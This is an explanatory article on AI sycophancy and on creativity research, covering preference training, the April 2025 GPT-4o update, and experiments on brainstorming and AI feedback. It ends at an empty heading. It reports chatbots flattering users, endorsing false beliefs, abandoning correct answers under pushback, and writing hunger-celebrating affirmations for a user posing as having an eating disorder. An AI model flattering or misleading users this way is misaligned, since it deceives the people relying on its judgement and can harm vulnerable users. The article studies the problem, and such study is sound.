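# Intellectual validation by AI and its effects on belief quality and creativity

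## What does it mean for an AI to validate an idea, and why do chatbots do it?

To validate an idea is to tell someone that it is good or right, whether or not it is. The word also covers approval of a person's beliefs and conduct. Chatbots, which are programs built on large language models, tend to validate the ideas people bring them, such as a business plan, a short story, a theory of physics, or a guess at why a friend has gone quiet. Machine-learning researchers and psychologists who study creativity are interested in this tendency. Psychiatrists are too, because some users have come out of long conversations convinced of great discoveries they had not made.

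Suppose a user asks a chatbot what it thinks of her idea for an app that lets neighbours lend each other power tools. The chatbot answers that the idea is excellent and that she plainly has an eye for problems other people miss. Then it gives reasons: most drills go unused nearly all year, tools are expensive, and people like having a reason to meet their neighbours. All of this may be true, but the reply leaves out who pays when a borrowed saw injures somebody and whether anyone has already tried the same thing in her town.

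The word "validation" covers three different parts of that reply: the verdict that the idea is excellent, the warmth toward the user in the remark about her eye for problems, and the choice of which evidence to show her. The choice of evidence is the hardest to notice, because every fact is accurate and only the selection is biased. Evidence is one-sided when the facts or examples are chosen because they fit what the user already thinks. A reply can have one of these parts without the others. A good teacher can be warm and still tell a student that the plan will fail, and a chatbot could decline to give a verdict but still leave the user more convinced than before by listing the points in favour.

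### Sycophancy and its relatives

This fault is usually called sycophancy, a word that Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace to the Greek for "fig" and "to show". In everyday English, a sycophant flatters the powerful to get something. AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive, since nobody can observe a model's intentions directly. They define sycophancy by what the model writes, as a tendency to agree with, flatter or side with the user at the expense of accuracy. Social sycophancy affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image rather than a factual claim.

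Researchers do not agree on which behaviours count as sycophancy. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours in them by target (the user's position or the user as a person) and by whether the model expressed them openly or through framing, omission and tone. Forty-four of the papers dealt with models that openly give in to a factual error, while only one dealt with models that quietly defer to a user or lower their standards. These differences matter in practice, because two well-known tests of sycophancy rank the same models in opposite orders. SycEval, which counts how often a model gives in to factual rebuttals, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model it covers. ELEPHANT, which measures how models protect a user's self-image when giving advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic.

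Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems. The experts disagreed widely about particular behaviours. On average, they judged selective presentation of facts to be about as sycophantic as open agreement, and they also recognised unwarranted praise as sycophantic. But they gave near-neutral ratings to deference that shows only in tone, softened feedback or avoided criticism. This is a problem for people who ask a chatbot to comment on an idea, because softening feedback is a very likely way for it to spare their feelings.

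Sycophancy about ideas is also hard to measure because there is often no correct answer to score against. A test can check whether a model knows the capital of Australia, but not whether it correctly judged a tool-lending app. Ye and colleagues describe a proposal to call a model sycophantic when it moves further toward the user's stated position than a perfectly rational reasoner would on the same evidence. This helps, but someone still has to decide what the rational reasoner would have done.

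Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the judgement proves right. A forecaster who says "80 per cent" should be right about eight times in ten. In calibrated critique, praise and criticism track the quality of the idea. A chatbot that calls every plan excellent will be right about the excellent ones, but the user can't learn from its praise whether her plan is good, because it would have said the same about a bad one.

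### How preference training produces agreement

A language model starts as a base model, which has learned to predict the next word across a huge body of text. Its developer then turns it into an assistant through post-training. This usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. Preference training follows, in which the developer adjusts the model using human judgements of which answers are better. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

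In RLHF, raters see a prompt with two candidate answers and pick the one they prefer. The developer fits a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to thousands of these choices. It gives every answer a score r, and in the common version the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If two answers have equal scores, raters should be equally likely to prefer either one, and if answer A scores one point higher, they should prefer it about 73% of the time. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A slight preference among raters for answers that agree with the user, other things being equal, is enough to teach the chatbot to flatter, even if nobody asks for flattery.

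Evidence that chatbots lean towards the user's opinion goes back to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), by Sharma, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic. They asked five assistants of the time for feedback on mathematical solutions, arguments and poems, then asked again after adding a sentence such as "I really like the argument" or "I wrote the poem". The feedback became more positive even though the text under review had not changed. It became more negative when the user said they disliked the text.

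To look for a cause, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from a data set that Anthropic had used in training and had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They then worked out which features predicted the human choice. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. The raters also preferred truthful answers, so their bias toward agreement was modest and not their only preference.

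The bias was clearer where the truth was hard to check. Sharma and colleagues compared persuasive answers that endorsed 266 common misconceptions with answers that corrected them. The preference model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher in almost half of cases. Human raters, working without internet access, also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder, and a user's new theory is likely to be similarly hard to check.

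The 2023 work could not settle when training would amplify this bias, because its results were mixed: optimising against the preference model increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) showed that the direction depends on whether endorsing a false belief earns more reward than correcting it. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β·r), where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the developer optimises, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Suppose a prompt contains a false belief that the untrained model endorses 30% of the time. If endorsements score one point higher than corrections, training with β = 1 raises endorsement to about 54%, and β = 2 raises it to about 76%. If corrections score one point higher, β = 1 cuts it to about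 14%. If the untrained model never endorses the belief, the probability stays at zero whatever the rewards.

Whether selecting for higher reward scores makes a chatbot more or less sycophantic therefore depends on how agreeing and correcting answers score on each prompt. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts in which the user suggests something false, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. When they then picked the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger batches, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest, as the theory predicts. They also conjecture that the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also grades the answers, since that person already holds the false belief.

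Among the experts whom Ye and colleagues surveyed, 88.7% agreed that preference training is the primary cause of sycophancy. More recently, however, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of openly available models, from raw base models to finished assistants, on multiple-choice questions. Every base model shifted toward an answer that someone in the prompt had claimed was right, and shifted further for a professor than for a stranger with a bad record. Preference training cannot have caused these shifts, because base models have not yet gone through it.

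When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, but every post-trained version gave them up more often than its base did. Preference training did not always make this worse. Tülu-3 models backed down most often right after supervised fine-tuning and less often after preference training, while OLMo-2 models backed down more after each stage. These were mostly small models answering with a single letter, so the result may not apply to a long discussion of somebody's novel. Preference training seems to make models more agreeable by building on a tendency already present in the text they learned from.

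*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens inside a model when a user states an opinion. Seven models answered exam questions preceded by a line such as "I believe the right answer is B", where the stated answer was always wrong. They agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. That figure includes questions a model would have got wrong unaided, so it overstates how often the opinion turned a right answer into a wrong one. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and a technique called the logit lens shows which answer the model would give if it stopped at a particular layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the early layers showed no preference for either answer. Without the user's opinion, a preference for the correct answer formed between about layers 16 and 19. With the opinion, that preference never became strong, and the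 user's answer became the more likely one at around layer 19. A broader change in the model's internal state followed a few layers later. The researchers could reduce the sycophancy by transplanting internal activity between the two conditions at the critical layers, which is evidence that those layers help to cause it.

Users' claims of expertise made almost no difference in that study. Yao and colleagues found an effect of standing, but they mostly varied the standing of third parties and used a finer measure than whether the answer flipped. Sycophancy also seems to take several forms inside the network. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) examined three proposed modes of it across 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text told the modes apart only 57.8% of the time. From layer 14 onward, however, their internal traces were perfectly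 separable, so two replies that read alike to a user may have been produced in different ways.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The most public case began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started a two-day roll-out of a new version of GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The company wanted the default personality to feel more intuitive, but users found it absurd. On OpenAI's own forum, the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* complained that the model called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". Other replies were more worrying. The newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test, credited to Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

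On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI tried to tone the model down by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before any conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It published a short first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that week. OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that the model had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called the post relatively thin and thought it more notable that OpenAI had published one at all.

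OpenAI gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also reported that memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases. The company called this an early assessment, and it gave no measurements in either post that would separate the effects of the changes. Still, the thumbs buttons closely match the arrangement that Shapira and colleagues later singled out, because users grade answers about their own ideas.

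OpenAI's testing missed the model's sycophancy. None of the evaluations used to approve a launch tracked it, although OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged it. The automated evaluations of the model's behaviour looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company relied on the evaluations and the A/B test instead, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The A/B test was a weak check because it measured users' approval, and a signal from users' approval had already helped to shape the model.

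OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics look good. OpenAI said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

### Who notices flattery, and who wants it

Some users notice when a chatbot validates them uncritically and try to prevent it. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit, dating from the second half of 2025. Many people had learned to spot stock openings such as "Perfect" or "Excellent question". Others tested the chatbot. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up gave it deliberately weak business ideas and found that it supported them all. People also put the same question to a rival chatbot, posed as somebody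 else when asking about their own work, or reworded a question to see whether the model contradicted itself. After detecting the behavior, some gave the chatbot a more critical persona or changed how they phrased their requests.

Noshin and colleagues found that users dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation from chatbots for emotional support, and the researchers argue that removing it entirely may be a mistake. Inflated self-importance came up in only about 0.26% of cases by a rough keyword count, but this is weak evidence of how common the problem is, since people fully persuaded by the flattery have no reason to post complaints about it.

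In a more controlled study, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026), 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated the chatbot. Readers could easily tell a bot built to flatter from one built to challenge. Their ratings fell into three clusters, which the researchers named uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Readers trusted obsequious bots less and excited ones more. Uncritical agreement was almost unrelated to trust, with correlations of −0.01 and 0.02 in the two main samples, and to the perceived quality of the information, but bots that rated higher on it also seemed more empathetic.

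Readers marked a chatbot down for grovelling but not for agreeing with everything, which is troubling for anyone who wants a second opinion. A developer who responded only to complaints about tone could remove "brilliant" and "visionary" without changing the verdict. Readers would then lose the flattery that could have warned them to doubt it.

The people in that study were also reading somebody else's conversation, and flattery may be easier to notice when it is aimed at another person. The preference can be clearer when participants talk with the chatbot themselves. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* summarises an experiment in which these participants consistently rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality and more trustworthy.

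### Does encouragement free people to think, or fix them in error?

Work on ideas includes idea generation (producing candidates) and idea selection (choosing which to pursue). The main argument for encouragement is that it helps with generation. People hold ideas back for fear of being judged, which psychologists call evaluation apprehension, and an odd idea that is never voiced cannot be improved. People in groups hold back less when they have psychological safety, the shared belief that they can speak up, make mistakes or propose something strange without being humiliated or punished. A chatbot that never ridicules ideas might offer individuals something similar at any hour, including those who have nobody else to ask.

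The argument against validating every idea is that it gives people no grounds for dropping the weak ones. Each new round of approval can also feel like independent confirmation, even though it comes from the same bias. In the extreme case, called a delusional spiral, a user's confidence in a false belief keeps growing over a long exchange as the chatbot affirms it. The belief is often grandiose, meaning that it inflates the person's own importance, powers or discoveries. Journalists and some clinicians use "AI psychosis" as an informal label, not a diagnosis, for psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen in connection with chatbot use.

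A chatbot can respond to an idea without flattering or attacking it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an affirming chatbot with a neutral one that lays out several perspectives without taking sides and, in some of its studies, with a challenging one that argues back. All of them have the same instructions on tone. Validation might help the woman with the tool-lending app go on to have ten better ideas, because nobody laughed at this one, or it might lead her to put her savings into it. Warmth may account for most of the benefit, and the inflated verdict and one-sided evidence for most of the harm. But it is also possible that people feel safe only when they are told they are right.

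## Does holding back criticism help people come up with ideas?

The advice to hold back criticism while people think up ideas comes largely from Alex Osborn, the American advertising executive who devised brainstorming. IO+'s *The value of a good brainstorm and how to make it work* quotes his 1948 rules. Brainstormers should aim for quantity, combine or improve on one another's suggestions, and welcome wild ideas, because it is easier to tone an idea down than to think one up. They should also withhold all criticism. Osborn thought this rule was the main reason the method worked, because discouragement and criticism "so often cramp imagination". But he wanted people to hold their criticism only until the next day.

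Osborn also claimed, in 1957, that the average person can think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone. Taylor, Berry and Block ran the first test of this claim in 1958, which Diehl and Stroebe (1987) describe in *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups*. Some people brainstormed in groups of four and others alone. The researchers then pooled the lists of four solitary people, counting repeated ideas once, to make what psychologists call a nominal group. The nominal groups had nearly twice as many different ideas as the real ones. Nominal groups did better in 18 of the 22 such experiments that Diehl and Stroebe list. The other four, all with pairs, showed no difference.

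This is strong evidence against Osborn's claim about groups, but we can learn little from it about his rule against criticism, because the people working alone were brainstorming too. To test the rule, researchers have to change how much judgement people expect, or tell some groups to criticise.

### Fear of judgement and waiting one's turn

Diehl and Stroebe ran four experiments to find out why people produce fewer ideas in groups than alone. They first tested whether people slack off when an experimenter will pool their ideas with everyone else's. Forty-eight German schoolboys spent 15 minutes suggesting ways to improve relations between Germans and foreign workers. The boys produced more ideas when they expected the researchers to assess them individually, but this explained only about 8% of the variation in output, while whether they worked alone or in a group explained 83%. Among boys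 who expected individual assessment, four working alone had 84 different ideas between them, about 13 of them good, while four working together had 32, three of them good. The average quality of the ideas hardly differed.

The next experiment examined evaluation apprehension, the fear of being judged. Thirty-six psychology students brainstormed alone. The researchers told some that judges behind a one-way mirror would rate their ideas for quality and originality, and others that psychology classes would watch a video of them. The rest were unobserved. The unobserved students averaged about 47 ideas per topic and the observed ones about 26. It made no difference whether the audience was judges or fellow students, or whether the topic was controversial. The observed students didn't report feeling less at ease, so people may censor themselves without feeling nervous.

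This result is the best evidence in the paper for encouragement. Expecting to be judged cut the students' output by almost half, even though nobody criticised them. Diehl and Stroebe explain the difference from the first experiment by what people thought the assessors wanted. The schoolboys produced more because they expected the researchers to compare how much they produced, while the students held ideas back because they expected to be judged on quality.

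The third experiment did not show, however, that fear of judgement explains why groups do worse than individuals. In it, 64 students faced the same threat of evaluation either alone or in groups. When students expected to be assessed individually, the threat cut the combined output of four people working alone from 102 ideas to 66, and that of real groups from about 53 to 40. When they expected the researchers to assess only the pooled ideas, the threat made little difference. If groups did badly because their members were already afraid, an extra threat should have hurt them much less than it hurt people working alone. The results pointed in that direction, but the difference was not statistically significant. With only two groups in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

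The largest loss came from having to take turns, which psychologists call production blocking. In their fourth experiment, Diehl and Stroebe put 60 students in separate rooms or in ordinary groups and asked them how to reduce unemployment. Some of the separated students had a panel of lights showing when any of the other three was talking, and could speak only when all the lights were off. Four separated students who could speak whenever they liked had a total of 103 to 106 ideas. Those who had to wait for the lights had 38 if they could hear the others and 46 if they could not, and ordinary groups had 56. The students who had to wait but could not hear each other had no reason to fear the group's judgement, yet they had fewer than half as many ideas as those who could speak freely.

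The groups talked for only 73% of the session, so they did not run out of time. In *Production blocking and idea generation*, Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx later proposed that the delay between having an idea and saying it interferes with thinking of the next one.

Willemijn Brouwer argues in the IO+ column that the laboratory tests didn't test brainstorming fairly. In the 1958 experiment, the groups had four members, although Osborn recommended five to ten, and one leader divided his attention between two groups. The researchers also pressed people to do their best, which makes it harder to suspend judgement. People can't necessarily follow the rules just because someone has explained them. These are reasonable complaints about the 1958 experiment, but they don't explain why students lost ideas while waiting for a light to go off. Larger groups would probably do worse. In a 1970 experiment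 that Diehl and Stroebe cite, Bouchard and Hare compared groups of five, seven and nine and found that the larger groups fell further behind the nominal groups.

Someone alone with a chatbot does not have to wait for colleagues to finish talking. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) write in *Innovating with Generative AI* that people will also tell a model ideas they would not voice in a meeting, but that the fear of judgement can return when they present those ideas to their superiors.

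### Groups told to criticise

*The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* (Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues, 2004) is the most direct test of Osborn's rule. The researchers gave groups of five students 20 minutes to find ways of reducing traffic congestion, with one member writing down the ideas of the other four. They studied 52 all-female groups at Berkeley and 39 mostly female groups in Paris. Some groups heard only the task. The rest also heard that the best way to find good solutions is to find many, and that they should say anything that came to mind. The researchers then told half of these groups not to criticise anyone's ideas, and the other half to "debate and even criticize" them.

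Afterwards, each person privately wrote down any ideas they had held back during the discussion and any new ones. The researchers calculated each person's total by adding the number of these ideas to a quarter of the number the group had produced.

| Instruction | Ideas per group, US | Ideas per group, France | Total per person, both countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 19.78 | 15.50 | 5.79 |
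| Do not criticise | 23.65 | 18.29 | 6.85 |
| Debate and criticise | 24.82 | 21.00 | 7.44 |

In both countries, groups told to debate produced significantly more ideas than groups given only the task. They also produced more than groups told not to criticise, but during the discussion this difference could have been due to chance. It was significant only in the total per person, with both countries combined. These results suggest that inviting criticism did not reduce the number of ideas and may have raised it slightly. The researchers counted ideas without rating them, so we can't tell whether debate led to better ones. They also varied only the instruction, not how much people criticised, and polite strangers may not criticise much even with permission.

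Nemeth and colleagues suggest that permission to criticise may make criticism feel less personal, so that people worry about it less, but they prefer the explanation that competing views make people think more widely. The American results fit this second explanation somewhat better. People told to debate reported more unspoken ideas than people given only the task, which would be surprising if the instruction had simply freed them to speak.

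The kind of conflict matters too. HEC Paris's *Not all team fights kill creativity* describes research in which personal clashes involving a team's key members weakened the trust and safety that people need to try new things. A group can argue about whether a congestion charge would work without attacking the person who proposed it.

### Sincere and role-played dissent

Many organisations try to get the benefit of disagreement without bad feeling by appointing a devil's advocate, someone whose job is to argue against the group. Charlan Nemeth, the social psychologist who led the debate experiment, doubted this would work. She describes two tests of the practice in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

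In the first test, people in groups of four decided how much compensation an injured person should receive. They communicated only by computer, and everyone favoured a low sum. Each participant then read messages from a member who wanted a high sum. The researchers had written these messages in advance. Some participants believed this was the member's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate. All participants read the same arguments. Those who faced the sincere dissenter then listed thoughts on both sides of the case, while those who faced the devil's advocate mostly listed more reasons for their original view.

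*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) measured solutions as well as thoughts. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each participant listed as many solutions as possible. The study compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Participants knew that one devil's advocate disagreed with the position they were assigned to argue and that another agreed with it, but did not know what the third believed. Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions. Even the devil's advocate known to agree with the position had no such effect, despite using the same script as the sincere dissenter.

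Nemeth argues that people treat a role-player differently because they can't change the mind of somebody who is acting, whereas a sincere opponent makes them consider that they might be wrong. She also argues that a dissenter helps even when mistaken, because the benefit comes from the thinking that disagreement provokes. If the same holds for machines, a user who orders a chatbot to play the harsh critic may find its objections easy to dismiss, but this is a guess, since these experiments involved only human critics.

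### What praise does to performance

Feedback research only partly supports Osborn's assumption that encouragement helps and discouragement hurts. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined 607 measured effects from studies with 23,663 observations. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 66th. But more than a third of the interventions lowered performance.

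In a later summary of the same work, Kluger and DeNisi report no evidence that telling people they had failed affected performance differently, on average, from telling them they had succeeded. They theorize that feedback works less well as it moves people's attention away from the task and toward themselves. If so, "you have an eye for problems other people miss" could be less useful than "the deposit would put people off", although it is more pleasant to hear. The meta-analysis covered task performance in general, not coming up with ideas specifically, so it is only indirect evidence about brainstorming.

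Exaggerated praise can also make some people more cautious. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014), in *That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*, asked 240 children aged 8 to 12 to copy a van Gogh painting. Each child then received a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called the drawing "beautiful", called it "incredibly beautiful", or gave no praise. Next, the children chose whether to copy easy pictures or hard ones from which they would learn more. Compared with plain praise, inflated praise led children with low self-esteem to choose easier pictures and children with high self-esteem to choose harder ones.

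The researchers think that inflated praise sets a standard that insecure children fear they won't meet. They also found that adults give more inflated praise to children with low self-esteem, the ones it seems to discourage. The result undermines the idea that more praise always makes people braver, although adults praised for a business plan may not react the way children praised for a drawing do.

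### Safety is not the absence of criticism

Psychological safety, the belief that speaking up will not bring humiliation, sounds similar to Osborn's rule. Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard, popularised the term. For *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she studied 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Members of teams with more psychological safety were more likely to ask for help, discuss their mistakes and seek feedback, and teams that did more of this also performed better.

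Seeking feedback and discussing mistakes both mean hearing that something is wrong. Edmondson said that by psychological safety she did not mean permissiveness or constant good cheer. A team where nobody criticises ideas might be very safe, or its members might be too afraid to say what they think. Her evidence is a correlation within one company, so it can't show that safety caused the better performance. Still, Bradley and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern in *Reaping the Benefits of Task Conflict in Teams*, where disagreement about the work went with better performance in teams that had high psychological safety.

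### Why generating and selecting ideas need different feedback

Much of the apparent conflict between Osborn and his critics comes from treating the search for ideas as one activity. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, separate its parts. In their model, each new idea is like a random draw from a pool of ideas of varying quality. An inventor can discard bad ideas, so the quality of the best idea matters, not the average. The best idea tends to be better when there are more ideas, when their average quality is higher, and when their quality varies more.

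Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and is measured in standard deviations above the average. The best of 10 random ideas then averages 1.54, and the best of 40 averages 2.16. Quadrupling the number of ideas adds only 0.62 because each new idea is less likely than the last to beat the current best. If the spread in quality grows by 40% while the average stays the same, the best of 10 also averages about 2.16. This supports Osborn's preference for wild ideas, and it suggests that fear does extra damage if people hold back their strangest ideas first.

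So far this assumes that somebody can recognise the best idea. Real people choose the idea that looks best, and their judgement is imperfect. Let r be the correlation between judged and true quality, where 1 is perfect judgement and 0 is guessing. The idea that looks best owes part of its high score to error, so its true quality is on average only r times as far above the mean as its judged quality. In symbols, the chosen idea has an expected quality of

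μ + r · σ · m(n),

where μ is the average quality, σ is the spread, and m(n) is the average best of n draws, such as 1.54 for 10 and 2.16 for 40.

With μ = 0 and σ = 1, if someone has 40 ideas but judges them badly (r = 0.3), the chosen idea averages 0.3 × 2.16 = 0.65. If someone has only 10 ideas but judges them well (r = 0.6), it averages 0.6 × 1.54 = 0.92. The poor judge would need more than 500 ideas to match that. So encouragement that raises the number of ideas from 10 to 40 makes the chosen idea worse on average if it also halves r from 0.6 to 0.3, and improves it only if r stays above about 0.43.

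Praise can lead to a bad choice in different ways. If a friend overrates every idea by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but the person may pursue the top idea even when none is good enough. If the friend calls every idea excellent, someone who relied entirely on that friend's judgment would have an r of zero and would do no better with 40 ideas than with one.

People generating ideas therefore need feedback that helps them produce more ideas, and more varied ones. This can include disagreement, as Nemeth's experiments suggest, but judging each idea is of little use while the person can still add more. People choosing between ideas need feedback that helps them tell the good ones from the bad. De Freitas and colleagues recommend separating the two phases because norms of building on each other's ideas produce more breadth, while critical norms refine a narrower set. Diehl and Stroebe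 recommend a similar sequence for a different reason. They suggest that people first develop ideas alone, so that nobody has to wait for a turn, and then meet to discuss and evaluate them.

The model can also be used to estimate roughly how much freedom from judgement improves the best idea. In Diehl and Stroebe's second experiment, students had about 26 ideas when they expected an audience and 47 when they did not. If the extra ideas had the same average quality and spread, the best idea would improve from about 1.98 to 2.22 standard deviations above the mean. If someone's r starts at 0.6, that gain disappears once r falls to about 0.53. The benefit would be larger if fear of judgement had also made the ideas more cautious, which the experiment did not measure.

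## What do experiments show about AI feedback and the quality of ideas?

The students in Diehl and Stroebe's experiments held ideas back when they expected other people to judge them. Someone working alone with a chatbot has no such audience, but the chatbot can suggest ideas, rewrite the user's, ask questions, give scores, or praise and criticise. Most experiments on AI and creativity vary what the AI contributes, and very few vary how approving it is and then measure the ideas people produce. Much of the evidence on validation is therefore indirect.

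### When the AI supplies the ideas

Early experiments often gave people ideas written by a language model. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write short stories and offered some of them ideas from a model. The help improved individual stories but made them more alike, which is a disadvantage when people are searching for one outstanding idea.

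People may come up with more varied ideas with a human partner than with AI. *Q&A* (McAuliffe, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 68 pairs of people and 72 individuals working with AI did brainstorming and creative writing. Those working with AI produced more, but the human pairs had more diverse ideas, and the benefit of a human partner grew as the work went on.

Getting an idea from an AI may also help less than it seems to. In a laboratory experiment by Atzori, Corazzini and Maggian (2026), asking the AI for ideas had almost no direct effect on performance, and helped mainly because people reused the AI's wording. Performance rose with the number of queries up to about eight and then fell. Design students in *The hidden costs of AI-assisted ideation* found ChatGPT quick and convenient, but using it was associated with less mental engagement and possibly with lower confidence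 in their own creativity. If their confidence did drop, AI help can discourage people even when the chatbot is always pleasant.

### Rewriting an idea or asking about it

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, compared several kinds of AI help in one experiment. They asked 486 British adults to find a new use for a feature that cars already have, such as a camera, a light or a sensor. One group worked without AI. The other four used GPT-4.1, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025:

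- **Rewriting.** People typed an idea of at most ten words, and the model turned it into a more original and useful one. They could edit the result before submitting it.
- **Suggestions.** The model offered three alternatives to the person's first idea, and later three ways to develop the idea further. People did the revising themselves.
- **Questions.** The model used facts about car technology and analogies from other fields to prompt alternatives. The person picked one, and the model then asked questions to help develop it.
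- **Ordinary chat.** People talked to GPT-4.1 however they liked, with no special instructions to the model.

Four people who had worked in the innovation department of a large carmaker rated every idea for originality and usefulness, and the researchers averaged these ratings into a quality score. To measure diversity, they used software to convert each idea into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how far it lay from the average of the other ideas in its group. Participants also rated how much the idea felt like their own, on a scale from 1 to 7.

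The second experiment gave 640 people the more ordinary task of inventing a product for British university students that would sell for less than £40. This time students rated the ideas. The researchers also added a group in which the model reworked each person's idea in stages and the person chose between versions.

The quality figures below show how many standard deviations each group scored above or below the group without AI.

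| What the AI did | Quality, car features | Quality, student products | Diversity, car features | Ownership, car features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the idea once | +0.55 | +0.50 | 0.309 | 5.03 |
| Rewrote it in stages | not tested | +0.39 | not tested | not tested |
| Asked questions | +0.36 | +0.49 | 0.379 | 5.71 |
| Made suggestions | +0.13 (not significant) | +0.04 (not significant) | 0.333 | 5.24 |
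| Ordinary chat | +0.02 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | 0.378 | 4.99 |
| No AI | – | – | 0.343 | 6.11 |

Rewriting and questions both led to better ideas than working without AI. An improvement of 0.36 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 64th, and 0.55 would move them to about the 71st. Suggestions made no measurable difference to quality in either experiment.

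Ordinary chat, the condition closest to how people normally use a chatbot, did not either. The researchers did not measure how much GPT-4.1 praised people's ideas, so the experiment can't show whether flattery was the cause. They think people need some skill at prompting to get useful help with a complex task, and that pasting the task into the chat is not enough. A newer model might also do better.

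In the car experiment, people's ideas moved closer to the average after the model rewrote them, and further from it after the model asked questions. The final ideas in the question group were more diverse than the rewritten ones by 0.76 standard deviations. In the product experiment this difference was only 0.39, and rewriting in stages led to about as much diversity as questions did. Ordinary chat also produced diverse ideas in both experiments, though Maier and colleagues suspect that some were unusual because they strayed from the task.

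People also felt that an idea was more their own when the model had asked questions about it than when it had rewritten it. Maier and colleagues say that questions preserve ownership, but this slightly overstates the result. In the car experiment, people without any AI scored 6.11 on ownership and the question group scored 5.71, a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations.

The researchers read 20 conversations from each of the four AI groups to see how people had used the help. In the rewriting group, 90% of people accepted the model's version without developing it. In the question group, 60% developed their idea substantially, and 40% went further and added something new. One person began with the idea of using car cameras for video calls and turned it into a personal security system after learning from the model that such cameras can work in low light and infrared. The question group also reported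 more mental effort, rating it 60 out of 100, against 41 for the rewriting group.

Some of the benefit of rewriting may come from better prose. In the product experiment, the students also rated how likely they would be to buy each product. Ideas that the model had rewritten once scored half a standard deviation higher than unaided ideas on quality, but slightly lower on intention to buy, averaging 2.24 against 2.34. Ideas from the question group averaged 2.51 on intention to buy. These comparisons are exploratory and the small gaps may be due to chance, but they are a reason not to assume that a polished idea is a better one.

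The experiments were not designed to vary how much praise each group received. They show that an AI can help people improve an idea without telling them whether it is good. But the questions may not have caused the improvement, because the group that was asked questions also received facts and analogies that might have helped on their own.

### Scoring people's ideas

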